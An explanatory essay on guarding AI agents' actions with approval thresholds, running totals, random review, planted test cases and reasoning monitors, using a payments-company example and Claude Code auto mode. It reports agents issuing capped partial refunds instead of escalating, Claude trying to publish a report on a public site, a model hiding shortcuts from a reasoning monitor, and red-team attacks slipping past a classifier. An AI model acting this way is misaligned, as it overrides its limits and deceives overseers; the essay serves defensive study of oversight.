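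Outside auto mode, Claude Code users can write an "allow rule" that approves certain shell commands in advance. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created one. About 5% of active users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

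*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. These users probably weren't trying to do anything dangerous, as the alternative was often hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so reading it carefully might not have helped.

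*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool therefore shouldn't stop requesting approval just because someone keeps clicking "allow". At the payments company, a manager's tenth approval of a supplier shouldn't create a permanent exemption.

A good guard prevents less harm when actions can bypass it. Suppose a quarter of the payments agent's actions skipped the two-stage guard. About five of the day's 20 harmful payments would run unchecked, and the guard would catch about 12 of the other 15. About eight would get through instead of three, and changing the threshold wouldn't catch the five that the guard never received.

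### Work in small steps

A limit on each action can also lead an agent to take a smaller action instead of escalating. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested six models on a request for a $1,200 refund, using software that capped each refund at $500. The agent was supposed to refund nothing and pass the request to a person. It did so in 48 of 60 trials. In nine others, it issued a $500 refund, though the customer hadn't agreed to accept less than the full amount.

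The cap held in all 60 trials, but in those nine, the agents paid money on a request that a person should have decided. This shows that an agent can choose an amount the rule permits when it should have stopped. It isn't evidence that agents split payments to get around limits, because each made one smaller payment rather than a series.

A series of small steps can also come from an ordinary division of labour. One agent might order equipment, another pay the deposit and a third pay the balance, with each amount too small to trigger review. Reid and colleagues describe harms that emerge from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. A guard that checks one action at a time can miss such a harm even if it judges every action correctly.

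### Training that hides the signal

Some triggers depend on what a model writes while it works, and training can weaken them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect from a small training run in which the scoring took the model's written reasoning into account. The model sometimes took shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without properly doing the task. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

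The run was not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted mentions of shortcuts would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the scoring caused the drop. About 64% of shortcuts were still mentioned in the reasoning at the end, so reading it remained useful.

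Such training doesn't always do visible damage. OpenAI accidentally let some automated graders read models' reasoning, and concluded that this hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The AI safety group Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the written reasoning). An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that when the training pressure was light, using a reasoning monitor in training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. The amount of pressure probably matters a great deal, and nobody seems to know in advance how much is too much.

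The payments company could cause the same problem while trying to reduce needless questions. Suppose a monitor escalates whenever the agent writes that it is unsure about an invoice, and developers penalise the agent for every escalation. The agent can improve its score by checking invoices better or by not writing that it is unsure. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the scores from safety monitors out of training altogether. Trinh and colleagues' method of rewarding useful questions is less risky, because an agent that doesn't ask about missing information loses the reward. But it requires training tasks where the developers already know what is missing.

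### Running totals

Suppose the company reviews every payment above $1,000. Ten payments of $900 to one payee in a week total $9,000, and none of them is reviewed. Now suppose the guard also requires review once a payee's total for the week would pass $2,500. The first two payments bring the total to $1,800. The third would bring it to $2,700, so the guard stops it. With these $900 payments, the payee can now collect only $1,800 that week without review, instead of $9,000.

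A cumulative limit is a simple rule, but deciding what to count toward it is difficult. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for online services, adds each new payment to the day's spending and blocks the payment if the total exceeds the daily budget.

The weekly total should cover the last seven days, not the days since Monday. Otherwise it returns to zero at a predictable time, which is how Jane's two checks escaped the bank's daily total. The guard should also count payments still in progress. If it counts only completed ones, several agents could each propose a $900 payment at the same time, and each would appear to be the first. *AESP* (Jian Sheng Wang, 2026), a proposed set of controls for agents that spend money, therefore has the guard reserve part of the budget for payments that haven't gone through yet.

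Agents that delegate work create another gap, because each new agent might start with a fresh budget. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, takes a helper's budget out of the delegating agent's budget, so they can't both spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own budget by delegating work. The developers fixed this error, but it shows that the budget counter needs testing as much as the limit does.

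A weekly total still allows two $900 payments a week, so all ten could go through in about a month. A second limit of $5,000 over 30 days would stop the sixth payment. Even without the second limit, the slower pace gives a defrauded supplier time to complain.

Totals also create false alarms, since many honest suppliers earn more than $2,500 a week. The company could base each payee's limit on its payment history and give new accounts a low one. That would keep regular suppliers out of the queue, but it would also let a dishonest regular supplier collect the most money without review.

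### Random review

Tracking the total for each payee doesn't help if the ten payments go to different accounts, but random review might. If the company randomly checks 5% of payments below the $1,000 line, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of checking at least one of the ten. If it checks 1%, the chance is about 10%.

Reviewers can miss a bad payment even when they check it. If they spot half of the bad payments they check, the 40% falls to about 22%.

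The company also can't check 5% of all payments, because its reviewers have time for only 93 cases a day beyond the guard's alerts. But it could check 5% of the payments between $500 and $1,000, where avoidance is most likely. If there are 1,500 of those daily, that takes 75 reviews a day.

Random review often finds a problem only after several payments have gone out. A reviewer who finds one bad payment should therefore be able to hold similar payments and check earlier ones.

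### A chance of review that rises with the stakes

With a fixed line at $1,000, a payment of $999 gets no review and a payment of $1,001 always gets one. That gives people a strong reason to shave off two dollars. The company could instead give every payment some chance of review and make the chance higher for larger amounts. One formula for a payment of amount *a* is

chance of review = 1 − e^(−*a*/*k*),

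where *k* controls how much review there is overall. If *k* is $15,000, the two rules compare like this.

| Payment | Fixed line at $1,000 | Rising chance |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0% | 0.7% |
| $900 | 0% | 5.8% |
| $1,100 | 100% | 7.1% |
| $9,000 | 100% | 45% |
| $50,000 | 100% | 96% |

Under this formula, splitting a payment doesn't change the chance that a reviewer sees at least part of it. The chance that a payment escapes review is e^(−*a*/*k*), and multiplying these chances for several payments gives the same result as one payment of the combined amount. A single $9,000 payment has a 45% chance of review. If someone splits it into ten payments of $900, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one of them is also 45%. Under the fixed line, splitting would have cut the chance of review from 100% to zero.

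Splitting a payment can still limit how much a fraudster loses, because a reviewer who stops one $900 payment hasn't stopped the other nine. The company can remove much of that advantage by also holding the other payments to the same account.

The bigger drawback is that 55% of $9,000 payments now go through without review. That may be acceptable for familiar suppliers, but severe cases, such as the $14,200 transfer to a new account, should always wait for approval. The amount is only a rough measure of the stakes, and a company with good loss estimates could use those instead. An invoice that someone withdraws and resubmits should keep the result of its first draw, because otherwise resubmitting would improve its chances of avoiding review.

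### Effects instead of labels

Totals and random checks don't help if the guard uses the wrong payment details. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a payment service that reads the amount from the authenticated checkout and ignores any separate description. If a $200 checkout arrives with a note giving the price as $1, the service rejects it. In Wang's design, the guard likewise reads the recipient and amount from the payment it is about to sign, and it sends anything it can't interpret to a person.

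Anthropic applies the same idea to code. It instructs Claude Code's classifier to judge a command by its real-world impact, treat a chain of commands as one action, and examine the contents of any script the agent has written before letting it run. The classifier also checks where data is going. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the second attempt, which would have made the report public.

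People can also write rules based on consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) organises permissions around consequences such as spending, sending and deleting, which people without a software background can follow. For the payments company, a rule about "money leaving for an account we haven't verified" would cover an invoice, a refund and a deposit, while a rule about invoices would miss the refund and the deposit.

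### Facts the agent can't change

The guard's information should also come from somewhere the agent can't edit. In Wang's design, the spending limits and running totals are kept in storage to which the agent has no write access. The agent can ask for a higher limit, but only the owner can grant one, after a fingerprint or similar check. Wang describes a way to test the design but doesn't report results, and notes that the protection fails if the agent can reach the signing software directly.

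If the agent can edit the supplier's record, it may copy the account number from the forged invoice into that record, and the payment will then match. The company should give the guard its own copy of the bank details and change that copy only after someone has phoned the supplier.

Delegation raises a similar problem. When one of Claude Code's agents gives a task to another, the classifier checking the second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's request would normally appear, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore also checks the task at the handover, while it is still clear that an agent chose it, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first.

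### A short list of forbidden actions

Some actions are so dangerous, or so rarely necessary, that the guard can always block them. For the payments agent, these could include changing the guard's rules or deleting its records. Blocking them doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability, and a persuasive message can't change the outcome.

Enforcing a rule in software is much more reliable than asking an agent to follow it. In another test from *Progressive Skill Discovery*, company policy required agents to offer a customer two alternatives before a refund. When the agents had only the written policy, they refunded the customer too early in 5 to 18 of 30 trials, depending on the setup. When software enforced the order in two of the setups, no agent did so. Correctly completed trials rose from 20 to 27 in one of those setups but fell from 25 to 24 in the other, because some models didn't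 recover after the software blocked them.

The list should be short because a ban that often blocks legitimate work gives people a reason to get around the guard. A ban on all payments to new accounts would stop the forged invoice, but the company would need an exception for every new supplier.

### Whether to keep the threshold secret

When agents from several organisations share a limited resource, an automatic brake can slow them down before the resource runs out. Reid and colleagues write that the conditions that set off this brake "must be opaque to participants", so that the agents don't game them. The pile-ups below published financial thresholds support this advice, since a supplier who doesn't know the threshold can't price an invoice just under it.

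But a secret threshold is hidden from honest suppliers too. They can't send an invoice early to allow time for review, or argue that the threshold is unfair or that the company applied it wrongly. Secrecy also makes it easier for the company to relax its checks without anyone noticing.

Hiding the rules from the agent also has a drawback, since Yang and colleagues found that agents stay within limits better when the task states those limits. Anthropic has chosen to be fairly open. Users can display the classifier's default rules, and a blocked agent receives the reason for the block. That reason can help an agent acting in good faith do the job properly, but a hijacked agent could use it to adjust its next attempt, so a limit on repeated blocks is still necessary.

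Secrecy may not last anyway, since a supplier who sends invoices every week will notice which ones are late. A known threshold also has some value to investigators, because criminals can reveal themselves by trying to avoid it, as law enforcement officials told GAO.

Random review avoids much of this conflict. The company could publish the formula for the chance of review without revealing to fraudsters which payments it will select. It could also tell suppliers what kinds of payment it checks, how long a check takes and how to object. It has more reason to keep the exact cutoff for the guard's risk score secret, because the number would be very useful to someone testing forgeries but of little use to honest suppliers. An auditor should still be able to see the cutoff.

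### Making review cheaper to accept

People avoid a review when going through it is more trouble than getting around it. Companies can discourage this with stricter rules, or with faster reviews that people have less reason to avoid. Suppose a manager splits invoices to avoid review because it takes two days and each late payment costs $50. The company could punish the manager, or it could cut the wait to a few minutes, which its reviewers can manage at 57 cases a day. The manager would then have little reason to split invoices, because review would no longer lead to late fees.

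Fraudsters will still split invoices to avoid review, however fast it is, because a reviewer might phone the real supplier. But faster review can make fraud easier to find by giving honest people less reason to split invoices. Suppose people split 100 invoices a month, and five of these are fraudulent. If faster review prevents 80 of the 95 honest splits, 20 split invoices remain, including the five fraudulent ones. The precision of an unchanged trigger for split invoices rises from 5% to 25%.

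Some evidence for this approach comes from Claude Code. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were being driven by constant prompts to bypass the checks entirely. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included a blocked action. Anthropic has also stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the classifier's extra computing. Among business customers, users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though the most productive engineers may have been the first to try it.

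Anthropic gives the share of sessions that bypass the checks only for June, before auto mode became the default, and a current figure would be more useful. Any later fall would also be hard to attribute to convenience alone, because auto mode is stricter as well as faster. It suspends the broadest allow rules while it is running. Those rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode, so this strictness lasts only while people find auto mode convenient enough to keep using.

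Companies should make reviews faster by shortening queues and reducing false alarms, not by checking less. Anthropic's paid testers could approve a command in a moment, and most of them let a dangerous one through. The phone call is the slow part of properly reviewing the $14,200 transfer, and the company can shorten the wait by having someone free to make the call.

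## Checking and adjusting triggers in use

At the payments company, people review only the actions the guard escalates. They find that about 40 of the day's 57 alerts were harmless, but nobody examines the other 9,943 actions. In this invented example, about 3.4 of those are harmful on an average day, but a real company would not know that number. It would hear about some of them when an unpaid supplier complained, perhaps weeks later, and might never hear about a duplicate invoice. It could therefore see false alarms fall every month without noticing that misses were rising.

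The records should at least show this gap. If the company counts every unexamined action as harmless, checking fewer actions will make the guard look better. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, avoids this by counting a case as neither a pass nor a failure if nobody inspected it or the inspection was inconclusive.

### Testing both sides of the line

Banks have the same problem with software that flags suspicious transactions, and some check a threshold by examining cases just above and just below it. If nearly all the cases just above it are harmless, the bank may be able to raise the threshold. If investigators sample cases just below it, which normally get no attention, and find many suspicious ones, the threshold is too high. CBUAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates,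 suggests that institutions with many transactions move their thresholds up and down in a test environment and measure the resulting alerts.

Suppose the payments guard stops every payment that scores 60 or more and, as before, a review is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 1%. If reviewers check 200 payments that scored 55 to 59 and find that six, or 3%, are harmful, the company should lower the threshold.

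U.S. Bank ran tests like this for five years and then ignored the results. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank had 22 rules for generating alerts and capped the number of alerts from the six busiest. Investigators regularly reviewed a sample of transactions from just below the caps. In November 2011, staff reported that about half of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had only about 30 investigators and would have needed more, and in April 2012 it stopped the tests.

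Prosecutors later charged the bank's parent company, which agreed to pay $528 million. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) reports that when the bank reanalysed six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports. About 9% of the additional alerts therefore led to reports, far below the 50% in the earlier tests. The tests covered only cases next to the caps, while the reanalysis covered the bank's monitoring failures more broadly. A sample from just below a threshold can help a company decide whether to move the threshold slightly, but it's a poor guide to all the cases below it.

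The caps, like a threshold that rises with the backlog, limit alerts to what the staff can handle. A company that uses such a threshold has to keep measuring the harm it lets through on busy days, and hire more reviewers if that harm is too high.

### What a clean sample rules out

Testing near the threshold can't find a forgery so good that the guard gives it a score of 5. To find one, the company needs to check a random sample of everything the guard lets through. But harmful payments are so rare among those payments that a sample will usually contain none, so a clean sample is only weak evidence that the guard isn't missing any.

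If a share *p* of the unescalated payments is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no harmful payment is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, if a sample of 300 payments contains no harmful ones, the company can be about 95% confident that the harm rate is below 3/300, or 1%. But a 1% rate across 9,943 payments would mean 99 harmful payments a day, about five times the total number of harmful payments the agent proposes. The true rate is about 0.034%, and at that rate nine in ten samples of 300 would contain no harmful payments.

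The reviewers have time for 93 cases a day beyond the guard's alerts. If they spent all of it on random checks, clean samples would rule out these rates.

| Clean sample | Rules out a harm rate above | Harmful payments a day at that rate | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 11 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 32 |
| 8,800 | 0.034% | 3.4 | 95 |

To get a bound near the true rate, the company would need almost 9,000 reviews, which would cost about $44,000. Even then, it probably wouldn't get a sample with no harmful payments, because 8,800 payments would contain three on average. If it found exactly three, the 95% range would be about 0.7 to 10 harmful payments a day. Fraudsters could also have changed their methods during those three months.

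All of this assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful payment they check. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The same arithmetic applies to raising a threshold. If reviewers find no harmful payments in a sample of 200 alerts from just above the current threshold, the harm rate there could still be as high as 1.5%. The company would need about 300 alerts with no harmful payments to show that those alerts weren't worth reviewing.

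The company can get more from its 93 daily reviews by checking suspicious payments more often. Suppose 500 of the day's unescalated payments score between 40 and 59, and the other 9,443 score lower. Over 20 days, reviewers check 1,000 from the first group and find four harmful, and check 860 from the second and find none. The first group's rate is 0.4%, or about two harmful payments a day. The company has to calculate each group's rate separately and weight it by the group's size. If it pooled the samples, four in 1,860 would wrongly suggest that about 21 harmful payments a day were getting through. The low-scoring group's rate remains uncertain, because finding none in 860 checks is still consistent with about 33 harmful payments a day.

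Jarmak illustrates the same trade-off for coding agents. If 2% of an agent's work is defective, an ordinary sample of 100 items contains about two defects, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 defects gives a much steadier rate, but the company has to reweight the results before drawing conclusions about ordinary work.

### Planting cases with a known answer

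The company can also create harmful cases itself. For example, it can run 300 forged invoices through the guard in a test environment to measure how many the guard misses, without using any review time. It can then slip a few into the review queue to measure how many the reviewers miss.

Many airports test their security staff this way. Their software adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this method counters the tendency to miss rare targets and gives screeners feedback they would seldom get from real threats.

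The scores are useful, but they overstate how well screeners perform. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, but detection rates were lower in those tests than on the planted images.

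Comparing individual screeners also takes many planted images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per person were enough for rough comparisons. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, required 159 per person in the first half-year and 324 in the last. The number rose because nearly everyone was finding most of the images by then, which left little difference between good and average screeners. The airport could restore that difference by replacing the easy images.

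It is less certain that planted cases help people find real threats. In one letter-search test in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary trials raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without noticeably more false alarms. But when every planted target was the same letter, people got no better at finding the other target letter. The paper also cites research that found better threat detection at airports that had adopted planted images. In the simulated breast cancer screening in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, planted targets increased detection but nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%, because people became more willing to report a target without getting better at recognising one.

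The payments reviewers already get 17 real frauds a day, so more forged invoices would teach them little. The company should plant harms they rarely see, such as a fake supplier created by an employee. If it plants two cases a day, they will make up about 3% of the queue, similar to the share at airports. With five reviewers, each would see about 100 a year. That is enough to track the team's performance from month to month, but too few to justify disciplining a reviewer for a bad quarter.

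### Planted flaws in AI agents' work

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research propose such tests for the companies that build the most advanced AI. These companies use AI monitors to check their own agents' work, and people review less than 0.01% of it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws throughout that work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

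Developers have begun testing their monitors like this, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's study of paid testers covered ordinary approvals, not the company's own safety reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues cite medicine as a precedent, as well as airports. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

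When the AI is an agent, the test must not cause real harm. In the payments queue, a planted invoice should look like any other, but the system must discard it whatever the reviewer decides. The company also has to leave planted cases out of its ordinary statistics, because two extra frauds a day would make the guard's precision look better than it is.

### When planted cases look fake

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests instead of the fraud. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, report that about one in six planted images looked artificial. A bomb might appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, for example. They had 83 screeners examine images from an airport and estimated that without badly aligned threats, the miss rate on planted images would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. So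 unrealistic images explain only a small part of the screeners' success there.

Forged invoices planted as tests could be easier to recognise if, say, the company always made them from the same template. Real frauds that reviewers have caught make better test cases, with the names and account numbers changed. But they leave out frauds that nobody has caught, so a high score on planted cases doesn't show that the company is safe from a new method. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, which probably makes detection rates look too high.

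Planted cases could also make reviewers lose trust in the company. A reviewer who spends 16 minutes on an invoice and then learns it was fake may feel tricked, and one who has seen several fakes may treat the next real fraud as another test. Airport screeners know the system monitors them, and some have said that the planted images make the work more engaging. The payments company should likewise tell reviewers that it plants cases, and reveal each one as soon as they have decided on it. It should also require the same phone call for every suspicious invoice, so that guessing which ones are fake saves no work.

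### How to read a published miss rate

A miss rate from a small test can be far from the true rate. Anthropic's 17% for auto mode came from 52 overeager actions, so the classifier missed about nine. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If the measured rate is *m*, the number of cases is *n* and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(*m* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

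Nine misses in 52 is a miss rate of 17%, but the true rate could plausibly be roughly 9% to 30%. The estimate for the payments guard also assumes 17%, so the guard might let through two to six of the day's 20 harmful payments. Its false alarm rate is much more certain, because 0.4% of 10,000 actions gives a range of only about 0.3% to 0.5%.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The set of 52 also leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic tuned the fast filter on this set until it missed fewer of these actions than the second stage did. A guard will usually do somewhat better on cases its developers used for tuning than on new ones.

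A fairer test uses a held-out set of cases that the developers never receive. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a two-week trial of this kind, run for Anthropic. Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into records of real agent work, then gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate, held-out set.

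On that held-out set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, but the held-out result is better evidence of improvement because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the classifier had started with a 12% miss rate on the held-out set, the gains and losses there would have brought it to about 8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

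Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The announcement doesn't give the number of attacks, which we would need to calculate a confidence interval, or the false alarm rate of the strengthened version. Without that rate, we can't tell how much of the gain came from a better classifier and how much from a stricter one.

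### A regular review

The payments company can combine these tests in a regular review of its trigger.

| What to log | How often to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Weekly | A growing share of alerts is harmless |
| Override rate (alerts that reviewers approve) | Weekly | It rises while precision stays the same |
| Time per case and time to a decision | Daily | Reviews get shorter or waits get longer |
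| Planted cases caught | Monthly | The guard or the reviewers miss more than before |
| Cases just below the threshold | Monthly | More than 1% are harmful |
| Frauds that surface later | As they appear | Several have something in common |

Some of these figures make sense only together. For example, a high override rate is a problem only if the number of harmless alerts doesn't explain it. Logging outcomes also gives the company feedback, which banks rarely get on their suspicious activity reports.

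The measured time to a decision should run until someone has dealt with the problem. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into three parts, from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company that logged only how quickly someone opened the case would have counted this as a success.

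The company should also check that a refusal stops the payment. Jarmak recommends testing an approval gate by making it fail on purpose. The company could refuse one planted payment, leave another unanswered until its review times out, and disconnect the guard during a third, then confirm that no money would have moved.

### Who may change a threshold

The people who run a trigger shouldn't be the only ones who judge it. In 2010, U.S. Bank's regulator objected that the employee who had validated the bank's monitoring software was also responsible for running it. The chief compliance officer later removed references to the bank's caps on alerts from a presentation for the chief executive. Subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine, a bank official, that the caps were dangerous, and FinCEN eventually penalised him personally.

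CBUAE's *Automated Transaction Monitoring* recommends limiting access to monitoring systems and requiring the compliance officer, the officer responsible for money-laundering reports or senior management to approve changes. At the payments company, the security team could propose a new threshold, and the finance director could approve it after hearing from whoever checks the sample of unescalated payments. The record of each change should include the old and new values, the reason, the evidence and a date for checking the result.

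Tightening a threshold can follow a quicker process than loosening it, because a few days of extra alerts usually do less harm than a few days of missed fraud. If a new kind of forgery appears on a Friday evening, the manager on call should be able to lower the threshold at once, with the change expiring on Monday unless the finance director renews it.

### Running two versions at once

Before loosening a threshold, changing the guard's instructions or replacing its model, the company should run the new version alongside the old one. Both versions score every action, but only the old one can stop or release a payment. The company will learn most from the cases where they disagree.

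Suppose that over five days the old guard raises 285 alerts and the new one raises 210. Both guards flag 190 of the same payments, so 95 alerts come only from the old guard and 20 only from the new one. Reviewers have already judged the 95, and they now check the other 20. Six of the 95 were harmful, compared with two of the 20. The new guard would save 75 reviews, worth $375, but catch four fewer harmful payments, worth $2,000 if reviewers would have stopped them all. The company should keep the old guard, even though the new one has better precision. If the result were closer, it would be sensible to run the comparison for longer, because there were so few harmful cases.

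A small change to a fixed rule may need only a test on last month's payments. But neither old records nor a silent parallel run can show how an agent would respond to being blocked, and it might find a safer way to pay or split the payment. So after the parallel run, the company should try the new version on a small share of payments before using it for all of them.

Live results can also change because the payments have changed, so *CARE* compares versions on a fixed set of cases. The payments company should keep such a set too, and add recent frauds to a separate one, so that it can tell whether the guard has got worse or the forgeries have become harder to detect.

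### Keeping money thresholds up to date

Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold, as it has with the $10,000 reporting threshold for cash since 1972. The company can raise its own threshold each January in line with prices. With 3% inflation, a $10,000 threshold would rise to $10,300 after the first year.

A threshold based on probability doesn't need the same adjustment. If the $5 cost of a review and the $500 cost of a mistake both rise by 3%, their ratio stays the same, so a review still becomes worthwhile at a 1% chance of harm. If reviewers' pay rises faster than the cost of a mistake, the company should recalculate the threshold.

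Raising the threshold with inflation doesn't keep the workload steady if the agent makes more payments each year. The company could raise the threshold further to keep the number of alerts constant, but it would then be basing that number on staffing, as U.S. Bank did. Before any increase beyond inflation, reviewers should sample the payments that would no longer need approval. If the threshold were rising from $10,000 to $12,000, they would sample payments between those amounts. The company would keep the old threshold for any group, such as payments to new suppliers, in which more than 1% of the sampled payments were harmful.
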